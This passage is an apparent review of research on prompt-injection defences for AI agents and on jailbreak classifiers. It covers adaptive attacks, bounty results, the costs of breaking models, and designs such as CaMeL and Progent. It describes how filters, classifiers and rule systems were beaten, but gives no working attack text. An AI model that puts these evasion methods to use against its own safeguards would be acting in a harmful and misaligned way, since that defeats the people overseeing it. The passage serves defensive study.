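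The choice of model also mattered. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting cut that to 47% and PIGuard to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have beaten these combinations too, but they didn't test this.

### What the contest added, and what the study leaves open

People and the search program faced the same defences and models in 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search tried each only once. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

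The share of submissions that succeed does not reliably measure a defence's strength. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions worked with the PromptGuard filter in place, compared with 9% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably depends on who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted attacks that had already worked.

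Nasr and colleagues say their figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differ. They think filters are still worth having against unskilled attackers. They left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before it reads outside material, because their attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The study also doesn't cover the jailbreak classifiers that AI companies have built for their own chatbots. It therefore shows that twelve published defences were much weaker than they had appeared in their designers' tests, but it doesn't show that every defence must fail.

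### AutoDojo: six attempts at improvement

An attacker with 800 queries, or with a filter's internal scores, is stronger than many real ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker much less access. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running and learns only how often an injection succeeded. In each of six rounds, a language model uses the results so far to write a new version of the injection, and the program keeps the best one at the end. The same injection also has to work on agents carrying out different requests, because whoever plants text on a web page rarely knows which agent will read it.

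They tested ten defences on five models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| Reminder | Added text | 39% | 40% | 68% |
| Spotlighting | Added text | 52% | 47% | 60% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54% | 49% | 63% |
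| DataFilter | Filter | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7% | 15% | 47% |
| Progent | System-level | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 3% | 6% | 49% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0% | 0% | 26% |

The sharpest change was against PIGuard, where the attack success rate rose from zero to 28%. Doubling the budget to twelve rounds raised it only to 31%. The same filter let through 10.5% of AutoDojo's attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku resisted nearly everything without any defence, so its low figure is weak evidence about the filter.

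AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues didn't let it return an old attack unchanged. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better.

The filters failed most often when the agent's actions depended on outside text. If someone asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the list is supposed to contain instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions can't easily tell an attack from a legitimate item. PIGuard missed 54% of attacks on requests of this kind, compared with 17% on requests that spelled out the whole action, but the 54% figure comes from only 24 cases.

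System-level defences restrict what the agent may do, regardless of how the text it reads is worded. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded no more than 9% of the time against any of these defences on these tasks. CaMeL, the strictest, stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 26% of ordinary tasks. ROPE reduced task completion much less, though several of AutoDojo's authors also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

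### Longer searches and teams of attackers

Damianakis and Psounis measured how attack success grows with the number of attempts on models with no added defence. Against Qwen3.6-35B, AgentDojo's fixed attack worked in 10.4% of scenarios. Repeatedly rewriting that attack raised the share to 67.0% after 529 attempts and 68.2% after 601.

The curve had nearly levelled off, but the model still had other weaknesses. A different attacker, trained in advance by other researchers using reinforcement learning, succeeded in 42.6% of the same scenarios on its first attempt, 84.1% within 41 attempts and 87.4% within 100. A flat curve may therefore show only that one attack method has reached its limit.

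Claude Haiku 5.5 was far harder to beat. The fixed attack worked in 4 of 97 scenarios, and no adaptive attacker succeeded in more than 6. However, Damianakis and Psounis used Qwen3.6-35B to write their own attacks, and a stronger model might have succeeded more often.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the attacking model matters. The attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams, which share notes and their best results. Together, the agents can query the target up to 320 times for each of 100 scenarios. The table gives their success rate across the scenarios.

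| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

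Gemini 4 Argon looked perfect until the attacker was as capable as the defender. Attacks then succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. If every query had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 26%. The attacking agents may have learned from their failures, although with 100 scenarios the difference could also be chance.

These rates probably overstate the danger to users. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the model had no reason to refuse them as harmful. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences Google runs outside its models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a group of agents running on GLM-5.3 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 queries per scenario.

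### Training against attackers who adapt

If training on old attacks fails, a designer can train on new ones that a program generates. Researchers tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The model got better at resisting attacks like those in its training, but the success rate of a family of attacks it hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacker had found two patterns that worked and kept producing variations on them, so the model learned to recognise those two patterns.

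Their own defence, RETA, changes how both models are rewarded. The attacking model gets a larger reward for a successful attack if the attack's strategy differs from those already recorded. The defending model is rewarded for ignoring the injection, for finishing the user's task, and for reasoning before each action about whether that action follows from the user's request.

He and colleagues then ran six adaptive attack methods against the finished defence, on tasks that hadn't appeared in its training. The table gives average success rates across the six methods.

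| Defence | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| PIGuard | 33.8% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.8% |

No single attack method succeeded more than 10% of the time against RETA. Qwen3-4B completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 61.9% without it. RETA's extra reasoning makes each answer slower and uses more computing power.

Part of the gain came from the variety of attacks in training. When He and colleagues trained the model only on fixed attacks, the most successful of the six attack methods beat it in 50% of cases. Training on the varied attacks cut this to 17.5%, and the full method cut it to 7.5%.

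But the test was small, with 40 cases for each attack method. The 7.5% is therefore three successful attacks, and RETA's advantage over MetaSecAlign on Llama is nine successful attacks to twelve, out of 240. The cases were hard, though, because He and colleagues preferred those in which the undefended model had failed. Both models are much smaller than those companies deploy, and the tests did not include an attacker like Kurakin and colleagues' team of agents. DeTorrent, the traffic defence trained in a similar way, also looked better before its attacker trained on extra padded copies of the same traces.

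### How far the comparison with fingerprinting goes

Static tests misled designers in both fields because they used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 5% to 96% once the attacks were adapted to it, and Deep Fingerprinting recovered once it was retrained on altered traffic. WTF-PAD's designers did retrain their attackers, but those attackers were weak. Similarly, a search with too few queries can make a language-model defence look stronger than it is.

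Retraining also favours the side that moves last. An attacker who faces a retrained filter can run her search again, just as a fingerprinting attacker can train on newly defended traces. Ma and colleagues make this point about AutoDojo and doubt that any defence that only inspects text can win such a contest.

Defences against website fingerprinting and prompt injection both have to let useful information through. WTF-PAD left the real packets in place, and a neural network identified the site from them. Similarly, an agent can still act on injected text under Spotlighting, which doesn't remove it. Removing more information makes browsers and agents less useful. Sending traffic at a constant rate slows page loading, and PIGuard removes sentences that the agent needs for its task.

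The attacker's work differs much more. A fingerprinting attacker can train a better classifier on labelled traces in the ordinary way. Attacks on language models are harder to automate. One standard gradient attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to adjust 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Reinforcement-learning attackers sometimes learn to raise their score without achieving the goal, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. More information doesn't always help. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo PIGuard's scores and the reasons its attempts had failed, its success rate against that filter fell from 28% to 23%, largely because it wrote text that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent.

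Nobody can recognise a website by reading thousands of packet times, and simple programs fool image classifiers better than people do. But people have often been better than programs at attacking language models, as they were in Nasr and colleagues' contest. People's lead may be shrinking. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks saved from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, while the researchers' own attack agents still beat Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios. But replaying saved attacks is a static test, so it doesn't show what the same contestants would achieve against the new models.

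Language also has no measurable equivalent of the Bayes limit. Overlap between harmful and harmless text helps the attacker, unlike overlap between defended traces, which protects the user. An email that says "please move the meeting to Thursday" may come from a colleague or from someone who wants the user to miss the meeting, and a filter that reads only the text cannot tell which. Calculating the best possible filter would require knowing how often each text an attacker might write appears with each intention. Recorded visits to a fixed list of sites supply such counts for web traffic, but language has no such list, so a tester whose attacks stop improving cannot check whether they have reached a limit.

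## 2025 and 2026: jailbreak classifiers, and the rising effort needed to beat them

Some AI companies guard their chatbots with filters that seem to take much more effort to beat than the published ones Nasr and colleagues studied. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Between early 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic made them harder to beat and greatly reduced the compute needed to run them.

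Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. They argue that someone without training would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions to make a weapon, and couldn't check those answers herself. A defence can therefore let through an occasional harmful answer and still prevent most of the danger.

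### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers, both permitted and forbidden. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. The classifiers, which are also language models, learn from all of this and from a pool of harmless requests. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples.

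The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other estimated, after every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and cut it off if the estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype model guarded by classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying over two months. Nobody found a single method that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power for everyday use.

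Anthropic's published figures for computing costs and refusals come from a later, lighter version of its classifiers. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, that version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The 4.4% comes from a static test, so it is weak evidence about adaptive attackers.

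A public challenge in February 2025 gave better evidence. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get its system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. Participants had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in normal service.

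### The 2026 version, step by step

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces that the model reassembled. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Both methods worked because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the original pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question as the model writes. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute than the pair, because a larger model had to check every answer.

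They next put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes on about 10%. It can flag too many exchanges because flagging one leads only to a second check. The full system would refuse about 360 exchanges in a million. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this design cut the computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed.

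Most of the remaining cost came from running the small classifier on everything, so the final version replaces it with a linear probe. When a language model writes a token, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, that it normally discards. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token t = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high score means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't produce a high score. Training also gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Otherwise, the probe would learn to give high scores to innocent opening sentences that came before harmful ones.

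The probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The decision then combines both scores:

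final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and the combination worked better than either did alone.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk find is a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

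| Design | Computing, relative to the original pair | High-risk finds | Finds per million queries | Requests refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 500 |

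Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not get the system to answer all eight questions. But one vulnerability is too few to show that this system is stronger than the others. If attackers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as they did against the original pair, 198,000 independent attempts would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time, with an average of 3.7.

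No one in the bounty found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the two-classifier cascade, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What the savings mean

Cunningham and colleagues' headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of any design in the table (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43). Compared with the original pair, the reduction is about 29-fold.

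This fits Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports an overhead of roughly 1% of the compute used to run the guarded model. If the original pair added 23.7% to that compute, 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The match is only approximate because Anthropic measured the two overheads on different models.

The newer version refuses about 32% fewer harmless requests than the original pair of classifiers in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues measured the original pair on production traffic and found that it refused 730 harmless requests per million, compared with 500 for the newer version. Using the original pair's published rate of 3,800 per million instead gives a fall of 87%. The 500 may include some requests that deserved refusal.

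Most of these refusals are probably mistakes, though, because few people ask a chatbot for help with such weapons. If 20 requests in a million are dangerous and the system catches all of them, 480 of the 500 refusals, or 96%, are false alarms. A low base rate protects Tor's users from an eavesdropper's classifier, but here the defender runs the classifier, and its errors block harmless users' requests.

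### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures protection by how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The institute, a government body, had found one in every system it tested. The table combines the report's results with a figure for the slower of the two developers from *State of Jailbreaks* by Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team.

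| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Model with downloadable weights compared with a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

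The 40-fold rise in the first row comes from comparing two different tasks, because the expert used an already public jailbreak on the earlier model but had to invent a new method for the later one. If someone published that method, the next attacker might again need only minutes, until the developer blocked it. The figure therefore depends on how quickly developers respond to published attacks as well as on how strong their classifiers are.

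Expert time is also "a pretty rough metric", as Davies puts it. It depends on who is attacking and what they have learned from earlier systems. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

In a public competition that the institute helped run, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes most of the progress to the money and staff that companies put into building and testing defences.

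More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is far longer than the ten minutes listed in the table for misuse outside biology, though the systems and tasks may differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Attack prices in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates what an attacker would have to spend. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a program that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

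The program found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24.

These prices depend on how the tester counts jailbreaks. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns against simply dividing total spending by the number found. Suppose a $10,000 search finds 100 jailbreaks, an average of $100 each. An attacker might well find her first for about $100 if they are unrelated, but she could spend thousands to find one if all 100 are variants of the same idea. Grading errors also affect the estimates. When people checked a sample of Gemini's answers, they found that the automated grader had missed 21 of 85 harmful ones,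 so Gemini may be cheaper to break than estimated.

An attacker with a better method can also spend much less. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that needs to know only whether the classifier blocked each attempt. The attack found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers with 660,000 queries and cost about $330. With some extra prompting, the model's answers to harmful questions scored 68% on average for technical detail, compared with zero before the attack. Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated attack it knew of to succeed under such conditions. A similar run against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210.

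The $330 leaves out most of the effort. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts exempt from bans. If a company banned every account after 100 blocked queries and the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 queries, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. For this reason, the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations instead of judging each one separately. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added countermeasures against the method.

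Even so, the attack shows how much the size of a test matters. It made more than three times as many queries as all the participants combined in the 1,736-hour test of the 2026 classifiers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, later ran the attack at Anthropic and scored the results with the company's latest deployed classifier. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack avoided the classifier 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

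Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers less than they used to. Complicated attacks can distract a model so much that its answers become unreliable, which gives the defender some protection even after the classifier fails. Across 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the institute's automated attack. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this protection, although in a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task the average loss was 40%.

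### A settled price or a temporary lead

One can read these results as the contest settling in the defender's favor, because attacks now take much more effort. An attack that once took minutes now takes an expert hours, or a research team months, while the classifiers add only about 1% to the cost of running a model. Many people who might misuse a chatbot have neither the skill nor the patience to beat the classifiers. Delaying the rest is also useful, because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. The AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the arrival of a dangerous ability and the point at which malicious people can easily use it.

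But the 1% covers only computing, not the researchers who look for new attacks, redesign the classifiers and respond to reports. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched the model. A constant-rate traffic defence needs no such effort to withstand new classifiers.

The two readings differ over what would happen if a developer stopped this work. A good test would be to leave one version of the classifiers unchanged for a year or more and let attackers return with new methods. The February 2025 challenge was a small version of that test, and the unchanged classifiers lasted five days. The 2026 design is probably stronger, but the institute's attack suggests that it too would need regular repair. AI also keeps getting cheaper, which lowers the cost of any attack that depends on it.

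The evidence therefore suggests that developers stay ahead of skilled attackers only while they keep spending on defence. The defences may already be strong enough to stop people with little skill, at least for weapons questions put to the best-defended models. But an attacker who fails against Fable 5 can try a model that costs $58 to break, if it is capable enough for her purpose. In December 2025 the institute estimated that models with downloadable weights were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and their users can remove most safeguards cheaply. A strong defence on one model therefore only delays misuse unless other developers protect theirs as well.

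### From one subject to many

Questions about weapons are unusually easy to screen, since few people have a harmless reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. In cybersecurity, defenders and criminals often make the same request, because a company and an intruder both look for flaws in the company's software.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block everything in the first two groups, including exploit development, which security professionals do every day. They also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, so an attacker has to make a dangerous request look even more harmless to get it through.

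That margin made the defence more disruptive for users. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and a less capable model answered instead. If a typical session contained 20 requests and only one request triggered the safeguards in each affected session, 5% of sessions would mean 0.25% of requests, five times the refusal rate of the classifiers for weapons questions.

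Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. Its new classifier blocked the technique over 99% of the time, but Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

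Disruption to users has since fallen again. After an August update, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, though the safeguards still triggered more often than those of another Anthropic model, Opus 5. Disruption can therefore rise when a developer releases a more capable model or guards a new subject, and then fall as the classifiers improve.

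Outside weapons, stopping universal jailbreaks may also be too modest a goal, because a single answer that reveals a serious, unknown flaw in widely used software could do great harm. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores how far an attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Reviewers can raise the rating if a single output is dangerous enough. The rating also depends on the date. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated as serious just before the flaw became public in December 2021, but would rate as harmless today because every scanner detects it.

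A classifier that sees only the conversation can't tell whether the person asking owns the software. Anthropic has partly moved that check outside the classifier by offering the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable with strong safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting spares approved users many false alarms, but a criminal who steals an approved account also gets the weaker safeguards.

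## 2025 and 2026: limiting what an injected instruction can do

An attacker who faces a filter can keep rewording a prompt injection until it passes. Some defence designers avoid this contest by assuming that hostile text will reach the model and restricting what the agent can do afterwards.

These defences are the nearest counterpart to constant-rate traffic. Tamaraw sends packets on the same schedule whatever page is loading. Similarly, an agent that fixes its actions before it opens an email will take those actions whatever the email contains, so a cleverer injection doesn't help the attacker. Both approaches have drawbacks because they can't adapt. Tamaraw wastes data by not adjusting its schedule to how much a page needs, and the agent fails at some tasks because it can't change its plan in response to what it finds.

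### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. It extends an idea Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model controls the tools and a second, without tools, reads the untrusted text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the paper's main example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited.

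The first model, the planner, sees only the user's request. It turns the request into a short program:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Ask the reading model which document Bob requested.
3. Ask the reading model for Bob's email address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send it to that address.

The planner never sees the notes, the name or the address, so text in the notes can't directly alter the plan. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a related defence, makes this point. The reading model does see the notes, but it has no tools to carry out instructions in them. The program can also require the reading model's answer to take a set form, such as a single email address.

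An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the five steps. It labels each value with its source and who may read it, and a value inherits the labels of whatever it came from. Bob's address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might always let the assistant read notes, but require the user's approval before it emails anyone the user doesn't already trust.

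The table shows how this works against four attacks, if Bob's real address is on the trusted list.

| What the attacker puts in the notes | Two models without labels | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the user's inbox | Blocked, because the plan has no such step | Blocked for the same reason |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The attacker gets the document | The interpreter asks the user |
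| The name of a different document | Bob gets the wrong document | Blocked only if the policy stops Bob from reading that document |
| A false account of what the meeting decided | A summary of the notes repeats it | A summary of the notes repeats it |

CaMeL stops the second attack only if the user rejects the strange address, and a user who has approved dozens of harmless ones may approve it out of habit. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

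Data can also leak indirectly, through side channels. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two of these, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers. Suppose a program reads a private file and then loads a picture from the attacker's website. If the attacker can cause an error between those steps only when the file contains a certain word, the attacker learns that the word is there when no request for the picture arrives.

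### What planning in advance costs

CaMeL's designers reported a fairly small loss of usefulness with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss with two other models. In its tests, CaMeL stopped all four fixed attacks but lowered task completion by about 20 percentage points. The table compares the results on AgentDojo, using the o3 figures given by Narisetty and colleagues.

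| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Time per task, no defence | Time per task, CaMeL | Input tokens, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84% | 77% | – | – | 2.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 38% | 11 s | 165 s | 10.6 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 37% | 14 s | 105 s | 3.9 times |

The o3 completion rates come from runs under attack and the others from runs without an attack, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, a better planner probably loses less task completion, because the planner has to plan in advance for everything the task might require. Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of their five models.

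Even a perfect planner can't handle some tasks, such as carrying out the actions on a to-do list, because it would have to plan them before reading the list. The extra time may matter less for an assistant working in the background than it does on the web. Few people would wait nearly three minutes for a page to load, but an assistant that takes that long to send an email is still useful.

### Progent's rules on tool use

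*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent change its plan as it works, but checks every action against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments the agent may give it. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to the user. Ordinary software does the checking and blocks any action that no rule allows.

In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. Suppose the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the language model proposes rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the attempt because no rule lets the agent send email.

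The weak point is the language model that updates the rules, since it reads outside text and an injection may persuade it to add a permission. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to compare the old rules with the new ones. If A stands for the set of actions that a list of rules allows, the new rules take effect automatically only if

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

which means that they allow nothing the old rules didn't. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient passes this test. Adding permission to send email fails it, and takes effect only if someone approves. On AgentDojo, just 6% of updates needed approval.

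With GPT-4o as the agent, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every update automatically to imitate a careless user. This removed the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval, so the low rates depended on the rule-writing model's judgement. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

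### The June 2026 adaptive test

By 2026, designers had tested most defences of this kind mainly against fixed attacks. Such tests had already made twelve other language-model defences look far stronger than they were, so Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, so they had some interest in Progent doing well.

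They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. The test covered three of AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces, with eight user tasks in each, and they ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that already had permission, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. The table gives average attack success rates.

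| Workplace | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the harmless phrasing meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instruction. They used one handwritten template and didn't revise it after failures, so this is a weak test by the standards researchers now apply to filters. They also left out attacks that use only tools the agent is already allowed to call. AutoDojo's search is stronger evidence. It rarely beat Progent and never beat CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini.

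With the small model, Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under the fixed attack from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Ma and colleagues had measured a drop of at most seven percentage points with other models. A weak model may write rules that block actions the user needs as well as those the attacker wants.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write the rules, and that hostile text may lead a model to loosen them. The rules can also fail to help if they don't suit the tools. *INFUSE* (2026) applied simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line, and neither clearly reduced attacks. The Progent version also cut task completion by 64 to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. A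 single command-line tool can read, send or delete almost anything, which probably makes it hard to write a rule that allows only the task. But the researchers didn't port all of CaMeL, and they limit their conclusion to their own versions.

### AttriGuard: testing what caused an action

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, lets the agent read outside text and plan freely, then tests whether that text caused the action the agent proposes. At each step, it runs the agent a second time with the same request and past actions but a weakened copy of the outside text. Another language model makes this copy by rewriting commands as descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending the report. If the agent proposes much the same action in the second run, AttriGuard allows it. Otherwise the action probably came from an injection, and AttriGuard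 blocks it.

AttriGuard resembles MELON, which also runs the agent twice but replaces the user's request instead of the outside text. When He and colleagues attacked both, AttriGuard resisted much better. They adapted the search that Nasr and colleagues had used, told the attacker how each defence worked and which actions it had blocked, and allowed 200 attempts on each of 61 cases.

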